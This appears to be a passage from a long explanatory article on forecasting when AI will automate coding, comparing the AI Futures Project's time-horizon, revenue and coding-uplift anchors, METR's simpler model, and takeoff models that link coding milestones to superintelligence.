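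The automated coder is a reasonable compromise for a forecaster. It would remove a limit on research, it probably comes before parity, and its definition depends on fewer chosen numbers than the superhuman coder's. A government that wants a trigger for new rules has more reason to prefer a measure of acceleration, because faster progress leaves it less time to respond whether or not the company still needs programmers. Either milestone has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

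## How do forecasters put a date on an automated coder?

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast uses three proxies (time horizon, revenue and coding uplift) as "anchors" for the date of an automated coder (AC). For each anchor, the forecasters estimate its current level, its growth rate and its level when an AC arrives.

In the project's full model, the forecasters use an anchor to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute to find when that requirement will be met, based on the chips and researchers a company will have and the help it gets from AI. If chip purchases slow down, the date moves later even though the requirement stays the same.

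The forecasters share the model but choose their own inputs and adjust its output by judgment. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. These medians span just over two years, but the forecasters' 80% ranges are wider. Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

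### Time horizon

The project's December 2025 model relied only on METR's time horizon measurements. In its simplest form, the method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. If the horizon must grow 64-fold and doubles every four months, that takes six doublings, or two years.

Forecasters have a fair idea of how fast AI time horizons are growing but very little idea of how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In a December post by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon (the length of task an AI can complete with 80% reliability) of one month would be enough, or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. Those two answers are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months. By April 2026 he had lowered his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one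 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same growth rate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

A model's horizon also depends on the kind of task. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies. An automated coder would have to do both kinds of work, and the same AI may therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind as on the second, a gap equal to roughly two years of progress.

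The forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never produce. The AI Futures Project therefore expects each doubling to be easier than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A horizon that doubled every four months would by then be only about a thousand times its starting length.

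The assumption about how much easier successive doublings of time horizon become can affect the date more than all the others. In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that changing this parameter could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter. With Kokotajlo's December inputs, assuming that doublings never got easier delayed the date by five years, to 2034. If each doubling also took about four months, the date moved only to 2030.

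Horizons have grown faster since 2024, which may be an early sign that doublings are getting easier. In December, Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If he is right, growth should fall back towards its older rate once reinforcement learning makes up most of training, because companies will no longer be able to increase its compute so quickly. He also worried that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and to test on people. Forecasters would then have few or no new measurements when they most needed to know the shape of the trend.

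### Revenue

The AI Futures Project's revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, so the trend implies tenfold annual growth, which Anthropic has achieved for several years. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five to seven times a year.

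They then have to guess what the leading company's annual revenue will be when it first builds an automated coder. If a company has revenue of $100 billion a year and the guess is $1 trillion, it reaches that level in 12 months if revenue grows tenfold a year, 14 months if it grows sevenfold and 17 months if it grows fivefold. If the guess is $3 trillion, fivefold growth takes 25 months. These amounts are invented, but they show that a plausible change in the guess can matter as much as the growth rate.

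Because the model ties revenue to capability rather than to the calendar, it can account for a slowdown in data centre construction or for AI speeding up research. But revenue can grow for reasons unrelated to capability. One reader of the August update objected that a company can sell more AI "without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders". Another said that corporate trial projects and compute deals financed by the vendors could lift revenue while capability stood still. Revenue can also understate progress, because competition between several good models could hold prices down while the models improved.

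The forecasters choose a lower growth rate to try to account for changes in profit margins and in the compute used to serve customers. That correction is guesswork, so revenue is probably most useful as a check on the other anchors. If AI companies claimed that coding ability was rising rapidly while their customers' spending levelled off, the claim would deserve some suspicion.

### Coding uplift

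The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight. They extrapolate uplift minus one, which is the extra speed that AI adds. A rise from 1.5x to 2x, for example, doubles the extra speed from 0.5 to 1. If the extra speed keeps doubling at a constant rate, then:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

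The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Case | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Higher uplift needed | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Hardly any uplift now | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| More uplift now | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
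| Faster growth | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months. The main advantage of this anchor is that forecasters can disagree considerably about how much uplift an automated coder implies and still get similar dates. Time horizon lacks this advantage because the plausible requirements range from a month to a century.

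Present uplift matters far more, and the evidence about it conflicts. The low end of METR's experiments with developers is 1.04x, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gives 4x, and the dates these figures imply are more than two and a half years apart. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. He also considered a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI makes research staff 1.7 times as productive overall, which presumably implies a higher figure for coding alone.

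The formula is especially sensitive when uplift is small. Going from 1.02x to 1.04x takes one doubling, just like going from 2x to 3x. Hardly any experiment could distinguish a 2% speedup from a 4% one, yet the difference moves the date by five months. A forecaster who believes current uplift is close to 1.04x therefore has little reason to trust the formula's result.

Kokotajlo's final median, November 2027, is half a year earlier than the formula's date. In the full model, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the doubling time shortens as the automated coder approaches. His median also includes the time horizon and revenue anchors, which gave nearly the same answer. He found the agreement striking because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. The agreement is weak confirmation, though, because he chose all the inputs himself and already had a view about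 when the automated coder would arrive. The project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### The Anthropic staff surveys

Most of the evidence for a short doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which the AI Futures Project compares in its August update. In September 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users reported a median uplift of 1.25x. In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was 4x. The speedup beyond 1x therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings at roughly two months each.

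The forecasters adjusted the two-month figure because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend of Anthropic's models on the capabilities index. They counted the months as if it had arrived on the date implied by the trend, which lengthens the period from seven months to about twelve and a half and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

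Even after this correction, the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's two figures use different averages, which can be far apart even when the answers are the same. If five people report uplifts of 1x, 1.2x, 1.25x, 4x and 10x, the median is 1.25x and the geometric mean is about 2.3x, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change of average. The samples also differ. Heavy users of Claude Code probably gain more from it than their colleagues, so if the later survey reached a broader group, the comparison would understate the growth.

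Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters consider this likely but argue that the doubling time would still be about right unless the bias had grown significantly. Their argument holds if people exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor each time. If the true extra speed was 0.125 and later 1.5, half the reported figures, it still grew twelvefold. But if people overstate their total speed by a fifth each time, the true uplifts are about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the extra speed has grown 56-fold.

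The bias may well have grown, because someone who has not written code by hand for months has to remember or imagine how long the work used to take. Even two perfectly accurate surveys could not show whether the growth was exponential, since many curves pass through two points. In December, before there was a trend to work with, Kokotajlo had wished for a high-quality uplift study every six months for several years. The project switched to uplift without having those studies.

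### Does faster coding mean that coders are dispensable?

A reader of the August update questioned whether coding uplift could ever show that a company no longer needed its coders. Uplift multiplies the work of the people who use AI, so if there are none, even a 32-fold uplift produces nothing. The reader wanted evidence of AI working without human coders and thought it should count for much more than any speedup.

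The AI Futures Project replied that AI is continuously taking over more of the coding, until eventually it can do all of it alone. If so, uplift rises because people have less left to do, and it is a fair measure of how close AI is to working alone. The reader was only partly persuaded, because a programmer who plans a component and asks AI to write it is doing something quite different from a manager who asks for a change and leaves the planning to AI as well. To track progress toward the second way of working, the reader suggested looking at how much coding experience employees of small companies had before they successfully shipped software.

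The dispute is about the last few percent of the work. In the project's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100% (105% by default). The curve therefore crosses 100% at a finite level of capability, so the forecasters can calculate a date. They chose a ceiling above 100% because a lower one would mean people always remained better than AI at some important coding task, which they find unrealistic.

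Kwa's model has a ceiling of exactly 100%, so AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. He calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. In his model, a 20x uplift means that AI does 95% of the work and people do the rest, since 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Kokotajlo treats the same uplift as the arrival of an automated coder.

The continuous transition seems to better describe the past few years, in which AI has gone from completing lines to writing whole programs. But the last tasks may not be automated at the same pace. Halstead thinks weaknesses in judgment and trustworthiness may delay the automated coder. These weaknesses already lower uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them. But if judgment and trustworthiness improve more slowly than other abilities, growth in uplift will slow just as the automated coder seems to be getting close.

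### METR's simpler model

Kwa built his model partly because the AI Futures Model is so hard to check. His has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizon. It predicts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, counting the choice of experiments and the coding together, so it doesn't directly give a date for the automated coder.

The model is a loop. Research output depends on human labour, *L*, compute, *C*, and the share of tasks that AI can do, *f*:

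research output = (*L* / (1 − *f*))ᵃ × *C*ᵇ

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When *f* is a half, they can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, and when *f* is 99%, a hundred times as much. The exponents *a* and *b* set how much extra labour and compute raise research output. Research output then makes AI software more efficient, with diminishing returns. At a typical setting, once software is four times as efficient, it takes twice the research output to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

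Better software and more compute increase effective compute, which raises *f*, and the loop starts again. How quickly *f* rises is one of the two inputs that matter most. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of about 4.5 to 67 to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%.

The midpoints of Kwa's ranges give a rough date. They put *f* at 37.5% in January 2026, and effective compute must grow about two-million-fold for *f* to reach 99%. Kwa initially has software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold combined. At that pace, the growth would take a little under six years, until late 2031. In the simulations, automation speeds up research, but compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029, which slows it down. Their median date is 2032.

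Most of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. He assumes that AI never does all the work, that its capability doesn't accelerate on its own, and that more work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Even so, most of his simulations give 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

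That claim is stronger than the model can support by itself. Kwa built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours, and he describes the inputs as basically educated guesses. He doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He also based it on the AI Futures Model, so both assume that automation grows with effective compute. Their agreement shows that the early-2030s forecast does not depend on a particular assumption about time horizons. However, both models would be wrong if capability gains did not automate real work at close to the assumed rate.

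### How the forecasts have moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Its authors later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians, which readers often took to be 2027, were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median can easily fall after its most likely year. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that the scenario had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030, later than his model's output of December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify.

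There were indeed mistakes. With Lifland's median inputs, one version of the 2025 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement that December put it in December 2031. The project breaks the five years down roughly as follows:

| Change in the December 2025 model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Early automation speeds up research less | about 2 years later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
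| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year later |
| Revised inputs, mostly for time horizon | about 1 year later |

The largest correction was to how the model handled diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, improvements get harder to find, so the benefit fades. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Only about 0.6 of the five years came clearly from new evidence, which showed that horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than Lifland expected.

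The medians for the automated coder have since become earlier.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | none | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | none | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

New evidence accounts for most of the change in April. The AI Futures Project added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to its data and switched to METR's revised measurements, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he requires in response to evidence, but he relied on his judgment of one impressive model rather than a measurement.

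August's smaller change is harder to apportion among its causes. The forecasters added two anchors, revised their inputs, and stated explicitly that they were assuming no deliberate slowdown. Some had already been assuming this while others had not thought much about it, so the clarification may have moved some dates slightly without any change in the technology. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this too confident and reduced it to 60%.

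The largest surprise came three months later, when METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

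The November update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. An AI that replaces every researcher also has to write the code, so the forecasters presumably expect an automated coder by then too.

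This time new evidence moved the forecasts and showed that the model was wrong, but the forecasters could not confidently say why. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted, and those bottlenecks largely determine whether the acceleration will continue. He thinks the new forecasts are directionally correct but a little too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

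In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts METR's findings and concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also estimate a date by comparing the pace of events with a detailed scenario. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, about 21 months before its date for automated coding. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 28, and the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August median one month earlier because of this calculation.

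*Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that nearly all the scenario's predictions for August had come true by the end of September, though these were the easiest to verify. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026, the project's estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. New data explain part of the rise, but the project had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison.

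An average like this can hide the measure that matters most, which is uplift. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice. Those on the scenario's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The forecasters also explained that uplift looked so far behind partly because they had lowered their estimate of its level when the scenario began.

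If METR's November estimate is right, uplift went from being the measure furthest behind schedule in February to being ahead of schedule by November. According to Lifland and colleagues, AI was by then speeding up Anthropic's progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The change reflects how poorly anyone could measure uplift as much as how fast it had grown.

Other evidence from inside AI companies suggests that progress is much slower than the forecasts predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research work are far shorter than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and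 October 2026 than those forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

Naam's evidence and METR's do not necessarily conflict. They mostly concern different companies, and AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks while people still handled the long and messy ones. But an automated coder has to do those too, so a company's research could keep accelerating for some time while it still needed human coders.

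## How do coding milestones feed into models of takeoff?

Forecasters want a date for the automated coder mainly because of what might follow it. A takeoff model starts from a coding milestone and estimates how long AI will need after that to go far beyond human ability. The estimate depends on how much research remains once coding is automated and how much AI speeds up that research.

### Dividing human research time by a speedup

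*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes the method behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It assumes that the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and lists three later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing the experiments, with the same 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers required of an SC. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better at AI research than any person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task.

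They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute. They then divide that time by the AI research uplift, which rises as the AIs improve.

| Gap | Years for humans alone (median) | Uplift at the start | Uplift at the end | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, unless the SC is already an SAR | 5x | 25x | 0.3 years |
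| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25x | 250x | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250x | 2,000x | 0.16 years |

In the first gap, four years of human research would take 9.6 months at a constant 5x uplift and just under two months at a constant 25x. The uplift rises from 5x to 25x during the gap, growing by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, so it is about 11x halfway through the research. The first year's worth of research therefore takes about two months, the fourth year's worth takes about 18 days, and the whole gap takes a little under five months. The median in the table is shorter because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, which would eliminate the gap.

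Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, but their 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much research it would take to close the later gaps between milestones. They estimate that humans working alone would need between 2.4 years and a million years to close the last gap (80% range).

The uplift figures are also guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but people would still have to wait for experiments and interpret them. They list four ways plentiful coding would help a company: it could concentrate its compute on its best project, run smaller experiments, waste less compute on bugs, and test more in each experiment. They also lower the estimate because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying these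 effects gives an uplift of 5.8x, which they round down to 5x.

When they used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a speedup of 417x. They thought that was too high and chose 25x instead, based mostly on small surveys of AI researchers. Because the method failed at the second milestone, it only weakly supports the figure for the first, as they acknowledge. That first figure matters a good deal, because if a superhuman coder sped up research only 2x, and the speedup still reached 25x by the second milestone, getting from the first milestone to the second would take almost nine months instead of five.

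### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a single three-stage simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. In the first stage, AI takes over coding until the company has an automated coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher. The AI is then a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, the AIs keep improving themselves until they approach the limits of what intelligence can do.

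The project relaxed its definition of "superhuman AI researcher" but kept the name, whereas it had changed the name when it similarly relaxed the superhuman coder to the automated coder. The old definition required the AI to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The new one requires it to qualify as an automated coder and to make research choices as good as the company would get if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best one.

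AI's taste has little effect at the start of the second stage and a large effect by the end, because a company will use AI's judgment only where it is better than its staff's. A researcher with a taste of 2 learns twice as much from each experiment as one with a taste of 1. If five researchers have tastes of 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 4, their average is 1.6. An AI with a taste of 1 can replace only the weakest researcher, which raises the average to 1.7. An AI with a taste of 2 can replace everyone but the best, which raises it to 2.4. An AI with a taste of 4 is a superhuman AI researcher and raises the average to 4. From then on, every improvement in the AI benefits all of the company's research.

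How long the second stage lasts therefore depends heavily on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated. As a rough check on the model, Kokotajlo looked at the point where AI made coding about ten times as fast. By then, the simulated AIs had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which seemed plausible to him.

One milestone in the third stage is the superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the best taste rather than median taste. Two further jumps of that size multiply the speed of progress by about ten, which is how Kokotajlo and Lifland got from 25x to 250x.

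A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The project's test is whether it could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. The last milestone is superintelligence. The project warns that the model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for these two broad milestones are less reliable than those for the research milestones.

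### What partly automated coding adds

AI starts to speed up research well before the first stage ends, so the model combines human and AI labour into one quantity, which the project calls aggregate coding labour. The model divides coding into many tasks of varying difficulty and assigns people and AIs to them in the most productive way. Extra work on one task can only slightly make up for a shortage on another, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit the total.

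The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling of 105%. The choice of ceiling affects the whole path to the automated coder and whether AI ever reaches it. The table compares this curve with one whose ceiling is exactly 100%. Each step in the table is the same percentage increase in effective compute. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses the uplift rule from Thomas Kwa's model for METR, which assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed.

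| Steps after the midpoint | Share of tasks, 100% ceiling | Coding uplift | Share of tasks, 105% ceiling | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2x | 52.5% | 2.1x |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7x | 77% | 4.3x |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4x | 92% | 13x |
| 3 | 95% | 21x | 100% | no limit from people |

The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. By the second step, one gives about 60% more uplift than the other, and at the third step the difference is infinite. Evidence from the years when AI does half or three quarters of the work is therefore little help in determining which ceiling is right. In the AI Futures Model, coding uplift stays finite even at 100% automation, because the AIs need time and compute for each task.

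The model then combines coding labour with experiment compute to calculate how many experiments the company can complete. Each input is more useful when the other is plentiful. If the company has far more code than it can run, adding coders hardly helps.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how strong this limit might be with a thought experiment in which every researcher works 30 times as fast but the company's compute stays the same. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. From two informal polls, they guessed that researchers at leading AI companies would progress at 40% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute, and at 22% with a thirtieth. Research would therefore go about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22) instead of 30 times.

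Only the smaller poll, of six AI safety researchers, asked about having less compute, so the evidence is weak. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought research at leading companies depends more on compute. The forecasters' 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and no extra compute was 2 to about 200 times. An automated coder could therefore be anything from a useful tool to one that transforms research even without better taste.

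The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste to get total research effort. As in Kwa's model, that effort improves software, which raises effective compute. In this model, the increase in effective compute feeds back by raising both the share of coding that AI can do and AI's research taste.

### Do the doublings get faster or slower?

Once AI does all the research, takeoff can speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project describes this with a ratio, *b*, which is the time each doubling of AI research uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Doublings get faster if *b* is below 1 and slower if it is above 1.

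Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months. The table gives the total time until uplift has grown by various amounts.

| Growth in uplift | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (1 doubling) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4x (2 doublings) | 20 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| 32x (5 doublings) | 33 months | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 1,024x (10 doublings) | 39 months | 10 years | 26 years |

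If *b* is 0.7, any number of doublings takes less than 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months in total. Real progress would reach the limits of software before then.

The *AI 2027* model had a *b* of about 0.7. In the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, the median *b* is about 1.2, and *b* is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The forecasters became less optimistic about how quickly AIs' research taste improves after looking at how fast AI had moved from the level of poor human performers to that of excellent ones on other measures.

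The value of 1.2 comes from two effects that nearly cancel out. With the median inputs, doubling the efficiency of AI software improves research taste by about 19%. But because ideas get harder to find, the company needs about 24% more research effort to keep improving software at the same rate. Progress therefore slows by 4–5% each time efficiency doubles. Uplift doubles only after about four doublings of efficiency, and by then the next doubling takes 20% longer.

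This calculation leaves out new chips, because *b* describes what happens when only taste improves. A company that bought enough compute to raise its research effort by another 5% during each doubling of efficiency would stop slowing down. That is a modest requirement while doublings take months, but it becomes much harder to meet if they take days, since companies can't build new data centres that quickly.

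Only 17% of simulations have a *b* as low as the one in *AI 2027*, but 38% of all simulations go from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as that scenario's median. (The share of simulations with *b* below 1 is also 38%, but that is a separate figure.) A brief check by the project suggested that growth in compute is the main reason so many simulations are this fast, though automated coding also contributes.

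In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the training of the leading AI model to its takeoff model, because a better algorithm gives the company a better AI researcher only after the company has trained a model with it. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on a forthcoming test from P-Zero Research, which makes the predicted takeoff faster. According to Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

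### Would an automated coder set off a fast takeoff?

The best argument that it would is that plentiful coding lets companies get more out of scarce compute. Companies normally divide their compute among several teams, because a single team would leave most of it idle while writing code. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, giving a team all of the company's compute instead of a fifth makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. If coding takes almost no time, the team can start its next experiment as soon as the last one ends, and the same increase in compute makes it about five times as fast. A company with automated coders could use all its compute on its best idea and then move on to the next.

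However, someone has to know which idea is best. If AI's research taste lags well behind its coding, people will choose the experiments, and getting the code sooner may not help them choose much better ones. The company then gets a one-off gain in speed, and further gains have to come from compute or taste.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to test whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. Whether this happens depends on three quantities, which they multiply together:

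(gain in software efficiency per unit of research effort) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency)

If the product is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the effect fades.

For the first quantity, they use 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate from past models that the third is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index therefore requires software that is roughly 15% more efficient, which at historical rates takes about 15% more research effort. So each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models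 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speedup when Sonnet came out in February 2025, and use the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 as the later value. Rising from 1x to 4x over 16 points takes a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

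The 9% is probably too high for those months as a whole, because staff may overstate how much AI helps them and research effort rises by less than coding uplift. The points and the speedup also don't quite match, since staff were reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the speedup had gone from 1x to 1.5x over the first eight points and then to 4x over the last eight, the later gain would be 13% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

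The threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research that put the first quantity between 1.2 and 1.9, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use 1. At 1.5, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 10%. At 1.9, it would fall to about 8%, which is below the estimated gain. The estimates don't define research effort in quite the same way, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that no one should be confident about which side of the threshold AI progress is on.

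METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the condition is met. The condition depends on how much the next improvement will add, and AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more.

That could easily happen if AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminates the compute that process needs, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. Automated coders could produce several growth spurts without starting a lasting acceleration.

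Limited compute could also delay the gains from better algorithms. The paper discusses evidence that some past improvements in algorithms worked much better at large scale than at small scale. If future ones are similar, AI researchers could gain little from the algorithms they invent until the company had enough chips to use them at that scale.

Treating compute as fixed is the opposite error, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. A company could therefore keep accelerating, though more slowly, even if its software research alone could not sustain the acceleration.

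In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three years. His model gave lower figures, 26% and 43%, partly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Judging by the evidence since then, an automated coder would probably speed up research substantially, but a takeoff lasting only months would also require AI's research taste to be close to that of the best researchers. Forecasters who expect automated coding and that level of taste to arrive together should therefore expect a much faster takeoff than those who expect years between them.

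### The share of tasks is not the share of lines

Two older models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025), also link takeoff to the gradual automation of research, but don't treat coding as a separate stage. As the AI Futures Project describes them, both divide AI research, including hardware work, into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. As AI does a larger share of the tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more of them.

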